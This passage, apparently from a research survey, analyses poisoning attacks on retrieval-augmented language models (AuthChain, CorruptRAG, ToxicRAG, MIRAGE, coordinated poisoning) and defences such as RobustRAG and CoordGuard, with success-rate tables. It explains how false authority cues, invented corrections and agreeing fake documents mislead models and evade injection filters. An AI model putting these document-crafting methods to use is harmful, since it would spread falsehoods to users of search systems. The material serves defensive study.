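| Model | Half correct, answer replaced | Half correct, cues added | Three quarters correct, answer replaced | Three quarters correct, cues added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6% | 71.7% | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.1% | 55.4% | 16.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 55.5% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

The authority cues had the most striking effect on GPT-4o. With three quarters of the documents correct, it gave the false answer for about 3 questions when the poisoned document had only the replaced answer, and for about 54 when it also had the cues. Adding correct documents eventually stopped helping. When their share rose from two thirds to three quarters, the ASR with cues rose slightly for both GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

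The added cue combines several elements, any of which could have increased the ASR. It names an institution, gives a recent date, states outright that the false answer is correct, and repeats the key entities from the question. The test therefore cannot establish that GPT-4o trusts an official-sounding name more than its own knowledge and three quarters of the evidence. To isolate authority, the researchers would have needed a version that restated the false answer in the same words without the institution or the date, and other versions with only one of the two.

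The unenhanced document is also a weak baseline, because changing one answer in a genuine text can leave details that contradict the new answer. In the bridge example, a history with 1931 changed to 1913 might still name an engineer who was a child in 1913. A sentence that states the false date directly could make up for such contradictions, even if it cited no official source.

The test also does not isolate the effect of the model's memory. Every condition included at least as many correct documents as poisoned ones, so both the correct documents and the model's training supported the true answer. The researchers assumed, plausibly, that GPT-4 and GPT-4o knew whatever GPT-3.5 knew, but they could have checked this by asking those models the same questions without documents.

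*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), a later attack, provides some indirect evidence about endorsements. It built on AuthChain's method but had the document name the correct answer and explain why it was wrong. One variant replaced this explanation and the closing endorsement with a single sentence of denial. The average ASR over four models fell by only 3 points on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and by 7 points on MS-MARCO. Removing the denial lowered it by 13 to 21 points. In that attack, contradicting the correct answer mattered considerably more than citing an institution. These results don't settle how much the endorsement matters in AuthChain, which makes no explicit denial.

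The researchers also tested the evidence chain with true documents. They took 323 documents that supported the correct answer without forming a complete chain, rewrote them as chains, and mixed in false documents written by GPT-4. With half of the documents false, the rewriting raised average accuracy from 79.6 to 88.1 percent. With three quarters false, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7 to 88.2 percent. As in the earlier chain-of-evidence study, the rewriting probably added information as well as links, so either may explain the benefit.

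### AuthChain against InstructRAG and AstuteRAG

The researchers tested AuthChain against two methods that change how a model uses retrieved documents.

*InstructRAG* (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024) has a model explain its evidence before it answers a question. To create example explanations, a model receives training questions with their retrieved documents and correct answers. For each question, it writes a rationale explaining which documents were useful and how they led to the answer. A developer can then show the model some of these rationales as examples or train it on them. Showing examples raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions to 62.1 percent, from 56.8 percent when it simply read the documents.

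Wei and colleagues built the method for noisy search results, not deliberate deception. It teaches the model to find the document that best supports an answer, and a complete but false account can support one very well. The method does not check whether the document is true.

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) first has the model write a passage about the question from its own knowledge, if it has any that is reliable. The model then combines this text with the retrieved passages, labels each one as memory or retrieval, and groups those that agree. It discards irrelevant passages, proposes an answer for each group and chooses the one that looks most reliable.

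This makes a correct answer possible even when every retrieved document is wrong. In tests with Google Search, Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with and without retrieval conflicted on 19.2 percent of questions. The model's memory was right in 47.4 percent of those conflicts and the retrieved text in the rest, so always trusting either one would be right only about half the time. AstuteRAG chose correctly about 80 percent of the time. But its labels show only whether a passage came from memory or retrieval, not who wrote a retrieved passage or whether the institution it names endorsed it.

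AuthChain's average results over the six models were as follows.

| Defence and dataset | ASR | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructRAG, HotpotQA | 46.0% | 51.3% | 80.3% |
| InstructRAG, MS-MARCO | 39.3% | 56.8% | 82.8% |
| InstructRAG, Natural Questions | 41.0% | 54.2% | 75.7% |
| AstuteRAG, HotpotQA | 41.2% | 53.0% | 77.2% |
| AstuteRAG, MS-MARCO | 29.2% | 63.0% | 88.2% |
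| AstuteRAG, Natural Questions | 29.2% | 62.8% | 80.8% |

The researchers stress how much of the attack survived, and a system that gives the attacker's answer to 29 to 46 percent of targeted questions is not safe. But both defences cut AuthChain's success rate by about half or more, and AstuteRAG cut it by nearly two thirds on MS-MARCO and Natural Questions. The defences were more effective against the weaker attacks. PoisonedRAG's average ASR under AstuteRAG was between 8 and 16 percent.

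Substring scoring may distort these figures less than expected. For every attack, model and dataset in this comparison, the ASR and the accuracy add up to 100 percent or less. The sums would probably have exceeded 100 percent if many outputs had mentioned both answers.

According to the paper, AuthChain does well against both defences because its chain supplies convincing rationales for InstructRAG and its endorsement makes AstuteRAG discount the model's memory. This explanation is untested because the researchers did not try the chain and the endorsement separately under either defence. How well AstuteRAG worked depended heavily on the model. On Natural Questions, AuthChain succeeded against it 47 percent of the time with GPT-3.5 and 11 percent with DeepSeek-V3. A defence that relies on the model's memory should work best with models that remember more, and it can offer little help with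 questions about a company's private files.

### Reworded questions, conversations and other retrievers

When the researchers paraphrased the questions, AuthChain's average ASR rose from 87.0 to 88.7 percent on HotpotQA and fell by 3.0 points on MS-MARCO and 2.3 points on Natural Questions. These changes are within the margin of error. The attacker still has to predict what someone will ask, and the paraphrase test does not measure how many questions on the same subject that the attacker did not plan for would be affected by the document.

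Adding a conversation before the question reduced the ASR much more. The researchers had language models write three rounds of related dialogue leading up to each question, then tested the attacks on GPT-3.5. AuthChain's ASR fell from 90 to 61 percent on HotpotQA, from 74 to 54 percent on MS-MARCO and from 74 to 57 percent on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG's ASR fell to between 16 and 27 percent. The researchers suggest that the dialogue may have contained evidence for the correct answer. If so, the protection came from how the test conversations were written, and a real user who knew little about the subject would not supply that evidence.

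Switching from Contriever to BM25, an older method that ranks documents by shared keywords, is not a general defence against AuthChain, since it weakened the attack on only one of three datasets. On HotpotQA, BM25 retrieved AuthChain's document for 82 percent of questions, compared with 98 percent for Contriever, and the ASR with GPT-3.5 fell from 90 to 79 percent. On the other two datasets, BM25 retrieved the document more often than Contriever did, and the ASR rose by about 10 points.

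All of these tests use a simple pipeline with one search and one answer. *Architecture Matters* reports finding no earlier study of poisoning in systems where agents search repeatedly or several models work together. *One Shot Dominance* acknowledges that its results may not carry over to open-ended questions or to private collections with strict checks on new content.

### Results on newer models

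The six models in the original experiment are well out of date. In 2026, Zhurekbay and colleagues tested AuthChain again on eight models, with the same retriever, five documents per question and substring scoring. They used 100 questions per dataset and kept only those the system answered correctly before the attack. The table compares some of their results with the original figures for GPT-4o.

| Model | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions |
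|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original experiment | 88% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, 2026 test | 67% | 38% | 51% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 57% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 36% | 48% |

AuthChain's ASR against GPT-4o on MS-MARCO was 46 points lower in the new test, a larger gap than most of the differences between models. A poor reimplementation is unlikely to be the whole reason, because small Llama models gave similar results in both papers. Zhurekbay and colleagues probably lowered the ASR by excluding questions that the system already got wrong, where the attack had no correct answer to overcome. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4o between the experiments. Whatever the cause, the original averages of 78 to 87 percent are a poor guide to how often AuthChain would work today.

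Newer models were not consistently more resistant to the attack. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o on all three datasets, while GPT-5.5 was less vulnerable. Across the datasets, AuthChain averaged 73.9 percent on the four smaller or cheaper models and 49.3 percent on the four that the paper classes as frontier models. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest, without having tested it directly, that stronger models may be better at discounting invented authority when it conflicts with facts they know. If so, the improvement would not extend to recent events or internal documents that the models never saw in training.

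AuthChain's advantage over plain instructions has also become less clear. A simple injection attack, which, like HijackRAG, relies on a direct command, succeeded against GPT-5.2 on 91 to 99 percent of questions, far more often than AuthChain. Against DeepSeek-V4-flash, AuthChain did better on two of the three datasets. An attacker who doesn't know which model a system uses can't predict which kind of document will work better.

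The effectiveness of the defences varied just as much. AstuteRAG reduced AuthChain's ASR on GPT-5.2 to between 7 and 12 percent. On DeepSeek-V4-flash it made no difference for HotpotQA or Natural Questions, and on GPT-5-mini the ASR stayed between 43 and 65 percent. Zhurekbay and colleagues' version of InstructRAG instructed the model to treat the documents sceptically, without the worked rationales used in the original method. It reduced the ASR to between 13 and 26 percent on all three models. RobustRAG, which has the model answer from separate groups of documents and then combines the answers, reduced it to between 8 and 32 percent. A single poisoned document can influence only the group that contains it, which is a weakness of an attack that uses just one.

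## Documents that claim the accepted answer is out of date: CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG

An AuthChain document gives the target answer without mentioning the correct one, while CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG documents mention the correct answer and claim that newer information has replaced it. In the bridge example, the poisoned page would say that older histories give 1931 but that a recent review corrected the date to 1913.

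### Why a claimed correction is persuasive

For RAG to keep answers up to date, the model has to drop a remembered answer when a document reports that the facts have changed. A false correction exploits this behaviour, and the model cannot tell from the text alone whether the change happened. The false correction also explains why other documents contradict it, since every genuine page that gives 1931 fits the claim that older sources contain the old date.

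Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied the related problem of genuine documents that have gone out of date. They collected 317 real changes in medicine, law, software and platform policy. Models followed an up-to-date document in 97 to 100 percent of trials. For 50 of the changes, they showed models the old evidence twice, once with a question date before the change and once with a date after it. The dates alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old evidence stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched answers correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

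This study had no attacker, and the stated end dates were true, but it suggests why a false correction works. Large models act on a plain statement that an answer no longer applies, and an attacker can write one as easily as a publisher can. Such a statement may also influence a model more than the recent date in an AuthChain endorsement does.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried a reranker that favours recent documents and wording that signals a replacement. It reduced the errors caused by outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate. An attacker can invent both the date and the wording, so the reranker might rank a poisoned document higher.

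It is unclear whether attackers gain by targeting facts that could plausibly change. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) examines two benchmarks, DYNAMICQA and MULAN, that gave opposite results on whether retrieved text overrides changeable facts more easily than fixed ones.

### CorruptRAG: labelling the old answer as outdated

CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses one document per targeted question. The attacker must know the correct answer, which is usually easy to get by asking the system beforehand. In the simpler version, CorruptRAG-AS, the document repeats the question to help it rank in retrieval, calls the correct answer outdated and claims that newer data supports the target answer. In the other version, CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites this as ordinary prose. This is meant to make the document affect related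 questions too, but the experiments test only the targeted questions and rewordings of them.

The researchers tested 100 questions from each of the three usual datasets, with full knowledge bases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The generator read five documents, and a judge model scored the answers. The results are averages over ten runs. The table gives the range of ASR across GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo when each attack used one document.

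| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
| Prompt injection | 67–85% | 78–95% | 64–87% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89–97% | 84–98% | 85–94% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85–95% | 89–97% | 86–96% |

PoisonedRAG's documents reached the top five about as often as CorruptRAG's, so CorruptRAG's advantage must come from how its text affected the generator. The experiment does not isolate the effect of claiming an update, because the two attacks' texts also differ in other ways. Deleting any one of the words "outdated", "incorrect", "latest" and "correct" lowered the success rate by at most 6 points. The rest of the passage still contained the claim of an update, so this result mainly shows that a keyword filter would help little. The DenialRAG experiment, which removed the denial itself, is better evidence that contradicting the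 correct answer matters.

Adding correct documents helped much less against CorruptRAG than against PoisonedRAG. The researchers added five texts supporting the correct answer to each question and let the generator read ten documents. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG's ASR fell from 83 to 1 percent, while both versions of CorruptRAG kept an ASR of 74 percent. On the other two datasets, CorruptRAG's ASR was 72 to 81 percent. One would expect this if the generator accepts the explanation that the other documents are old. CorruptRAG's ASR was lower, at 50 percent, in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, whose added texts had an artificial ranking advantage.

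A filter for prompt injection did not stop CorruptRAG either. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to flag documents that contained explicit instructions. The model caught 83 to 96 percent of the prompt-injection documents but no more than 10 percent of the CorruptRAG documents.

### ToxicRAG: inventing a reason for the change

CorruptRAG does not explain why the answer changed. Lu and colleagues added an explanation in ToxicRAG, described in September 2026. A ToxicRAG document mentions the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly agree on the new answer.

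The paper's main example asks who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The correct answer is Greg Wise, and the attacker's target answer is Hugh Grant, who was also in the film. The false account claims that newly catalogued studio contracts revealed an old labelling error, and that several film archives have since changed their records. A film's cast can't change after its release, so the attacker invents a change in the evidence. An attacker could invent a similar story about almost any settled fact, including facts that would never need updating.

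A language model writes the document, and another call checks whether a model that reads only this document gives the target answer. If it doesn't, the first model revises the text. The unrevised documents accounted for much of the attack's success.

Lu and colleagues tested ToxicRAG and earlier attacks on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each attack used one document per question, and the generator read five documents. The table gives the range of ASR across the models.

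| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG-AS | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

AuthChain also worked when a different group tested it, but every result on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO was below 74 percent, the lowest rate in the original experiment. The original rates were not necessarily wrong, because the group used a different retriever, a different model to write the documents and a different scoring method. CorruptRAG-AS did much worse in these tests than in its own paper, where it matched the rewritten version.

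The CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG experiments both used prompts with an instruction to answer from the supplied documents, which may have raised these rates. Ahmed and colleagues found that a genuine but outdated document overturned 30 percent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 percent of a Qwen model's when the prompt had no instruction to trust the document. With an explicit instruction to follow it, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent.

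ToxicRAG sometimes succeeds with claims that a careful reader would probably reject. In one example that Lu and colleagues selected, a model repeated the claim that a wrist sprain gives a person the ability to fly. Small models may be unusually easy to fool, and nobody has published ToxicRAG results for a frontier model. But greater knowledge doesn't always protect a model. In a stress test by Ahmed and colleagues, a single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had given correctly without it.

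### How small indexes affect ToxicRAG's results

Lu and colleagues caution that their indexes were far smaller than the original knowledge bases. The Natural Questions index had 115 to 127 genuine passages, the HotpotQA index had 200 and the MS-MARCO index had 9,139. Each index also held all 100 poisoned documents, one for each question, so they made up almost half of the Natural Questions index and a third of the HotpotQA index.

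The single-document limit was looser than it sounds. On Natural Questions, poisoned documents filled 47 percent of the places in ToxicRAG's top five, or more than two places per question. The attacker had written only one document for each question, so more than half of the poisoned documents retrieved were about other questions. Those documents did not support the target answer, but they took places that genuine text would fill in a normal collection. The collection also held little more than one genuine passage per question to support the correct answer.

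On MS-MARCO, with its much larger index, poisoned documents took only 14 percent of the places, and ToxicRAG had its lowest success rates. Lu and colleagues ran a separate HotpotQA test with up to 100,000 genuine documents. ToxicRAG's ASR varied less with collection size than CorruptRAG-AS's did, but they ran the test only once.

The main results also come from single runs, and the question sets may differ between attacks because the program did not fix its initial sampling. The ASR could vary considerably as a result. When Lu and colleagues compared retrievers, they listed the same settings for Llama-3-8B as in the main experiment, but the ASR was 71 percent on Natural Questions, 70 percent on HotpotQA and 56 percent on MS-MARCO, compared with 88, 80 and 62 percent in the main results.

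With the lower figures, AuthChain would be 12 points ahead on Natural Questions and almost level on HotpotQA, and CorruptRAG-AK would be slightly ahead on MS-MARCO. The experiments therefore show that an invented history can mislead small models, but not that ToxicRAG is stronger than the older attacks. Lu and colleagues did not test any defences.

### The number of authorities and the document's rank

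ToxicRAG uses 15 institutions by default. Lu and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 and found little difference in ASR. They suggest that the benefit may already have levelled off within this range. They did not test a version that named no institutions, so the results don't show whether the list helped at all. Documents were limited to 220 words, so longer lists also left less room for the story.

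A higher rank did not make an attack more successful. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG placed a poisoned document first for 90 percent of questions, compared with 47 percent for ToxicRAG. But PoisonedRAG's attack success rate was 30 to 46 percent, while ToxicRAG's was 86 to 91 percent. Moving a poisoned document from first place to third may therefore do little to stop an attack if the generator still receives it.

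The MS-MARCO results are consistent with this. ToxicRAG got a poisoned document into the top five for only 66 percent of questions, but its ASR was 61 to 63 percent. Dividing the ASR by the retrieval rate suggests that the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time when the generator received a poisoned document. The same estimate for AuthChain is 69 to 79 percent. Both estimates are rough because the retrieval measure also counted poisoned documents written for other questions.

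### MIRAGE: poisoning without knowing the question

An attacker using CorruptRAG or ToxicRAG needs to know the question to dismiss its correct answer. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The attacker chooses one or more facts to falsify in a genuine document, such as a medical article, and MIRAGE produces a version with those facts changed but the same style and structure. The false version does not have to announce a correction, because it can pass for an ordinary source.

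MIRAGE first has a language model invent questions that six kinds of searcher, from novices to experts, might ask about the facts in the document. The model works some of these questions into the text so that the document ranks well for similar ones. It then revises the document repeatedly, using scores from two stand-ins for the target system. A retriever measures how closely the text matches the invented questions. A generator reads the false version beside the original, and a judge checks which version the generator follows. MIRAGE therefore measures and improves the document's credibility, whereas ToxicRAG relies on a fixed kind of story.

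The experiments used biomedical literature (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and documents about world events (TiEBe), with 1,000 trials on each. In every trial, the researchers added one poisoned document to a clean collection and asked a question from the original dataset that MIRAGE had not seen. GPT-4o mini answered from five documents.

The paper's ASR appears to count only cases in which the poisoned document reached the top five. It is undefined when no poisoned document did, and on BioASQ it is higher than the retrieval success rate. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated ASR for all questions, which is closer to the measure that Lu and colleagues used.

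| Facts falsified | Dataset | Retrieved | Success once retrieved | MIRAGE, all questions | PoisonedRAG, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | BioASQ | 76% | 78% | 59% | 39% |
| One | FinQA | 100% | 96% | 96% | 83% |
| One | TiEBe | 100% | 75% | 75% | 54% |
| Several | BioASQ | 40% | 47% | 19% | 9% |
| Several | FinQA | 41% | 43% | 17% | 17% |
| Several | TiEBe | 90% | 18% | 16% | 12% |

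An attacker who knew which fact users would ask about did not much need to know their wording. PoisonedRAG also did fairly well when it used MIRAGE's invented questions. Knowing the fact mattered much more, since success fell below one in five when the attacker had to falsify several facts without knowing which one a user would ask about. Still, one document that misleads on 16 to 19 percent of the questions about an article could affect many users, including some whose questions the attacker never considered. A defender who protected only a list of sensitive questions could miss such a document.

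Scoring the document on how well it misleads a model made the attack clearly more effective. On BioASQ with one false fact, adding this score lowered the retrieval rate from 80 to 76 percent but raised the success rate of retrieved documents from 61 to 78 percent. The estimated success rate over all questions rose from 49 to 59 percent.

Chen and colleagues also had the generator read 20 documents instead of five. The attack's success rate when the poisoned document was retrieved fell from 78 to 63 percent, which they attribute to dilution by genuine evidence. But the poisoned document now reached the generator for 95 percent of questions, so the estimated success rate over all questions stayed at about 60 percent.

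GPT-4o mini identified only 2.6 percent of MIRAGE's documents as poisoned, and their perplexity was close to that of genuine text. Comparing a suspicious document with the genuine one it resembles might work better, because the altered facts would stand out. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest checking factual consistency in future work.

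## Several false documents that agree with one another: coordinated poisoning and CoordGuard

AuthChain relies on one persuasive document, while in coordinated poisoning the attacker adds several documents that agree on the target answer. Each can be plain, because their agreement makes the claim look verified. In the bridge example, a local history page, an engineering page and a travel guide might all give 1913 as the opening year.

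Some defences also use agreement as a sign of truth. They compare the retrieved documents and choose the answer that most of them support. This works against a lone false document but can favour the attacker when several false documents agree.

### A tiny share of the collection, a majority of the top five

Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measured how often poisoned documents outnumber genuine ones in the text a model reads. The paper gives The Web Conference 2027 as its venue. For a question $q$, Li and colleagues define

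$$m_k(q)=|\mathcal{R}_k(q)\cap\mathcal{P}|,\qquad \rho_k(q)=\frac{m_k(q)}{k}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_k(q)$ is the set of top-$k$ documents and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of documents the attacker added. So $m_k$ is the number of poisoned documents retrieved, and $\rho_k$ is their share of the top-$k$. With $k=5$, three poisoned documents make a majority.

Suppose the attacker adds the three bridge pages to the Natural Questions knowledge base, which has 2,681,468 genuine texts. About one document in 894,000 is then poisoned. But if all three pages reach the top five, $m_5=3$ and $\rho_5=0.6$, so they make up 60 percent of the documents given to the generator.

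Li and colleagues ran four rounds of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. For each question, Qwen2.5-7B chose a plausible wrong answer as the target and wrote three short passages supporting it. The same model then answered from the top five retrieved documents. At least one poisoned passage reached the top five in 94.1 percent of cases, and all three did in 52.9 percent. In the cases where at least one poisoned passage reached the top five, the undefended system gave the target answer 57.6 percent of the time. The ASR figures below from this study also cover only those cases.

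In a separate test, the researchers varied the number of poisoned passages while keeping the question and the genuine evidence the same. ASR was 6.4 percent with none, presumably because the model sometimes made the same mistake on its own. It was 48.4 percent with one poisoned passage, 54.3 percent with two and 57.8 percent with three. The first passage therefore added 42 points, and the next two together added only 9.4. Agreement between passages helped the attacker little against an undefended system, but much more against defences that count agreement as evidence.

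### RobustRAG: answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG. The model answers the question from each document separately, or from small groups of documents, so that a poisoned one cannot affect how it reads the others. If a document doesn't help, the model can reply "I don't know", which the system ignores.

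Combining the answers is harder than counting votes, because "1931" and "it opened in 1931" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare keywords. The model then answers the question using the remaining keywords, without the documents. Another version combines the separate readings while the model is writing. At each step, it adds up the probabilities that the readings give to each possible next word and normally picks the word with the highest total.

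For multiple-choice questions, a plain vote is enough, and its guarantee is easy to state. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes that the leading answer and the runner-up receive from genuine documents. An attacker with $k'$ poisoned documents can add at most $k'$ votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

Suppose one of ten retrieved documents is poisoned, and the nine genuine ones give six votes for 1931, two for 1930 and one "don't know". The lead is four votes, so the poisoned document cannot change the outcome, whatever it contains. If two of five documents are poisoned, the guarantee applies only when all three genuine documents give the same answer, and if three are poisoned, it never applies.

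The guarantee therefore requires useful genuine documents to outnumber poisoned ones. A truthful document that doesn't answer the question doesn't count towards this majority.

With one poisoned document among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 percent of questions with short written answers. With five poisoned, they could not guarantee a correct answer to any question. Calculating these guarantees requires knowing the correct answer, so they can be used to evaluate the method on a benchmark but not to check whether a particular answer is safe for a user. In actual attacks with one poisoned document, the attack success rate was at most 15 percent with the defence, compared with 37 to 100 percent without it.

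Reading documents separately makes it harder to answer questions that combine facts from several of them, and Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) later tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA without an attack. RobustRAG answered 55 to 57 percent of questions correctly, compared with 71 to 76 percent for the undefended system.

### ReliabilityRAG: keeping the largest consistent set

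*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately, but uses the answers only to decide which documents to keep. A second model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. If the probability is at least one half, ReliabilityRAG records a conflict between the two documents. It then finds the largest set of documents with no conflicts among them (a maximum independent set), and the generator answers from the full text of those documents.

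When two sets are equally large, the method prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. In the paper's example, two of five documents are corrupted. Documents 1, 2 and 3 form a consistent set, as do documents 1, 2 and 5, numbered by rank, so the method keeps 1, 2 and 3. Shen and colleagues designed the rule for web search, where search engines have fought manipulation for decades and attackers should struggle to reach the top places. The rule makes less sense when a system ranks documents only by similarity, since PoisonedRAG's documents usually ranked first in Lu and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions.

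If the second model makes no mistakes and genuine documents agree with one another, ReliabilityRAG keeps exactly the genuine documents whenever fewer than half are poisoned. Every poisoned document then conflicts with every genuine one, so a consistent set cannot contain both kinds, and the genuine set is larger. By the same reasoning, if the poisoned documents agreed with one another and formed a majority, the method would keep exactly those.

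A weaker guarantee allows for mistakes by the second model. If at most a fifth of the documents are poisoned and the model's error rates are low enough, the chance of keeping any poisoned document falls exponentially as the number of documents grows. The limit on errors is strict. With eight genuine documents, the rate at which the model wrongly reports a conflict between two of them must be below 6.25 percent. The proof also assumes that errors are independent, although wording that misleads the model in one comparison could easily mislead it in others. In simulations with ten documents and moderate error rates, the method withstood about three poisoned ones.

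### How voting fails when false documents agree

In Li and colleagues' tests, both defences lowered ASR against the three poisoned passages only from 57.6 to 51.2 percent, while accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8 to 21.6 percent. ASR rose with the number of poisoned passages that reached the top five, from 22.8 percent with one to 51.9 percent with two and 59.1 percent with three.

Compared with the undefended rates in the controlled test (48.4, 54.3 and 57.8 percent for one, two and three poisoned passages), voting therefore helped considerably against one passage but hardly at all against two or three. The comparison is rough because the defended rates for one, two and three passages come from different questions, and the questions with more poisoned passages may have been harder to answer.

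Two false passages out of five can be enough to win a vote when the other three don't agree. Suppose two false documents give 1913, one document gives 1931, one gives 1930 and the last is about traffic. Then 1913 wins with two votes. This doesn't contradict the guarantees, because only one genuine document supports the correct answer.

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG had identical results because the experiment reduced them to the same rule. Li and colleagues required answers of a few words, used a plain vote for RobustRAG, and treated any two different answers as a conflict for ReliabilityRAG. ReliabilityRAG's largest consistent set was therefore the set of documents that produced the most common answer. The study did not test RobustRAG's keyword method or the model ReliabilityRAG uses to detect contradictions.

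Reading more documents can restore the genuine majority. In a single run with 20 documents instead of five, voting lowered ASR from 51.7 to 20.5 percent. But even without an attack, the undefended system answered only 20.4 percent of questions correctly in that run, so reading more documents may itself reduce accuracy.

### TrustRAG and CoordGuard: treating close agreement as suspicious

Poisoned documents written by the same process tend to have similar vectors, so *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides the retrieved documents into two clusters and looks for one that is unusually tight. To help avoid discarding genuine text, it also measures word overlap, which is lower in a cluster that mixes one poisoned document with genuine ones than in an entirely poisoned cluster. The model later weighs the remaining documents against its own knowledge.

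When only one document is poisoned, the clustering stage leaves it for this later stage by design. With one PoisonedRAG document per HotpotQA question and Mistral-Nemo-12B as the generator, clustering alone lowered the attack success rate from 68 to 54 percent, and both stages together lowered it to 13 percent. Shen and colleagues object that poisoned documents may not form a separate cluster, since attackers have good reason to make them resemble genuine ones.

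CoordGuard, which Li and colleagues propose, also looks for groups of similar documents, but it takes account of how closely they match the question. Let $s_i$ be the vector similarity between document $i$ and the question, and let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between documents $i$ and $j$. CoordGuard gives each pair of documents a weight:

$$W_{ij}=S_{ij}\,\min(s_i,s_j)$$

A pair gets a high weight only if the documents resemble each other and both closely match the question. CoordGuard scales each weight by subtracting the median weight for that question and dividing by the median absolute deviation, which measures how far the weights typically lie from the median. It links pairs whose scaled weight is above 1, and documents connected by links form a group.

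Suppose the top five results for the bridge question are the three poisoned pages, a history that gives 1931 and a page about traffic. The similarities in the table are invented. The median weight is 0.56 and the median absolute deviation is 0.14.

| Pair of documents | Similarity | Lower relevance | Weight | Scaled weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poisoned pages (3 pairs) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
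| A poisoned page and the history (3 pairs) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0 |
| The traffic page and any other (4 pairs) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | −1 |

CoordGuard therefore links the three poisoned pages and no others. It gives each group $C$ a score:

$$\Phi(C)=\bar{S}_C\,\bar{s}_C\,\log(1+|C|)$$

Here $\bar{S}_C$ is the average similarity within the group, $\bar{s}_C$ is its average relevance to the question, and $|C|$ is the number of documents in it. The poisoned group scores $0.9\times0.9\times\log 4\approx1.12$. If there were several groups, CoordGuard would consider only the one with the highest score. After CoordGuard removes the poisoned group, the generator receives the history and the traffic page.

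CoordGuard can remove the highest-scoring group every time, or only when the score is above a threshold. The threshold comes from questions with no poisoned documents, so a developer needs no examples of attacks to set it. The table compares these settings with the other defences. CoordGuard used the encoders E5 and Contriever.

| Defence | ASR | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
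| Voting (RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG) | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 31.3% | 29.9% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 27.0% | 21.7% |
| CoordGuard, threshold (Contriever) | 33.1% | 31.5% |
| CoordGuard, always remove (Contriever) | 21.1% | 25.4% |
| CoordGuard, always remove (E5) | 16.7% | 19.2% |

Always removing a group with E5 stops most attacks, but the system loses about two fifths of its correct answers when there is no attack. The threshold setting reduces accuracy very little, but the attack still succeeds a third of the time. At strict settings, CoordGuard did not clearly outperform BiRD, another filter that Li and colleagues tested, which had an ASR of 18.2 percent and an accuracy of 22.2 percent. CoordGuard's advantage was larger at settings that preserved more accuracy.

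Preventing the target answer usually did not lead the system to the correct one. Li and colleagues examined the cases where the attack had succeeded without a defence. With CoordGuard always removing a group of documents, the system answered 21.0 percent of these correctly, gave the target answer in 12.2 percent, gave another wrong answer in 60.8 percent, and declined to answer in the rest. Replacing the removed documents with lower-ranked ones raised the share of correct answers to 40.2 percent, but the experiment guaranteed that the replacements contained no poisoned text.

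### Why genuine documents also form groups

CoordGuard could also remove newspaper reports of the bridge's opening, just as it removes poisoned pages. The reports would all name the bridge, describe the ceremony and give the same date, so they would be similar to one another and highly relevant. CoordGuard's calculation doesn't account for who wrote a document or whether its claim is true.

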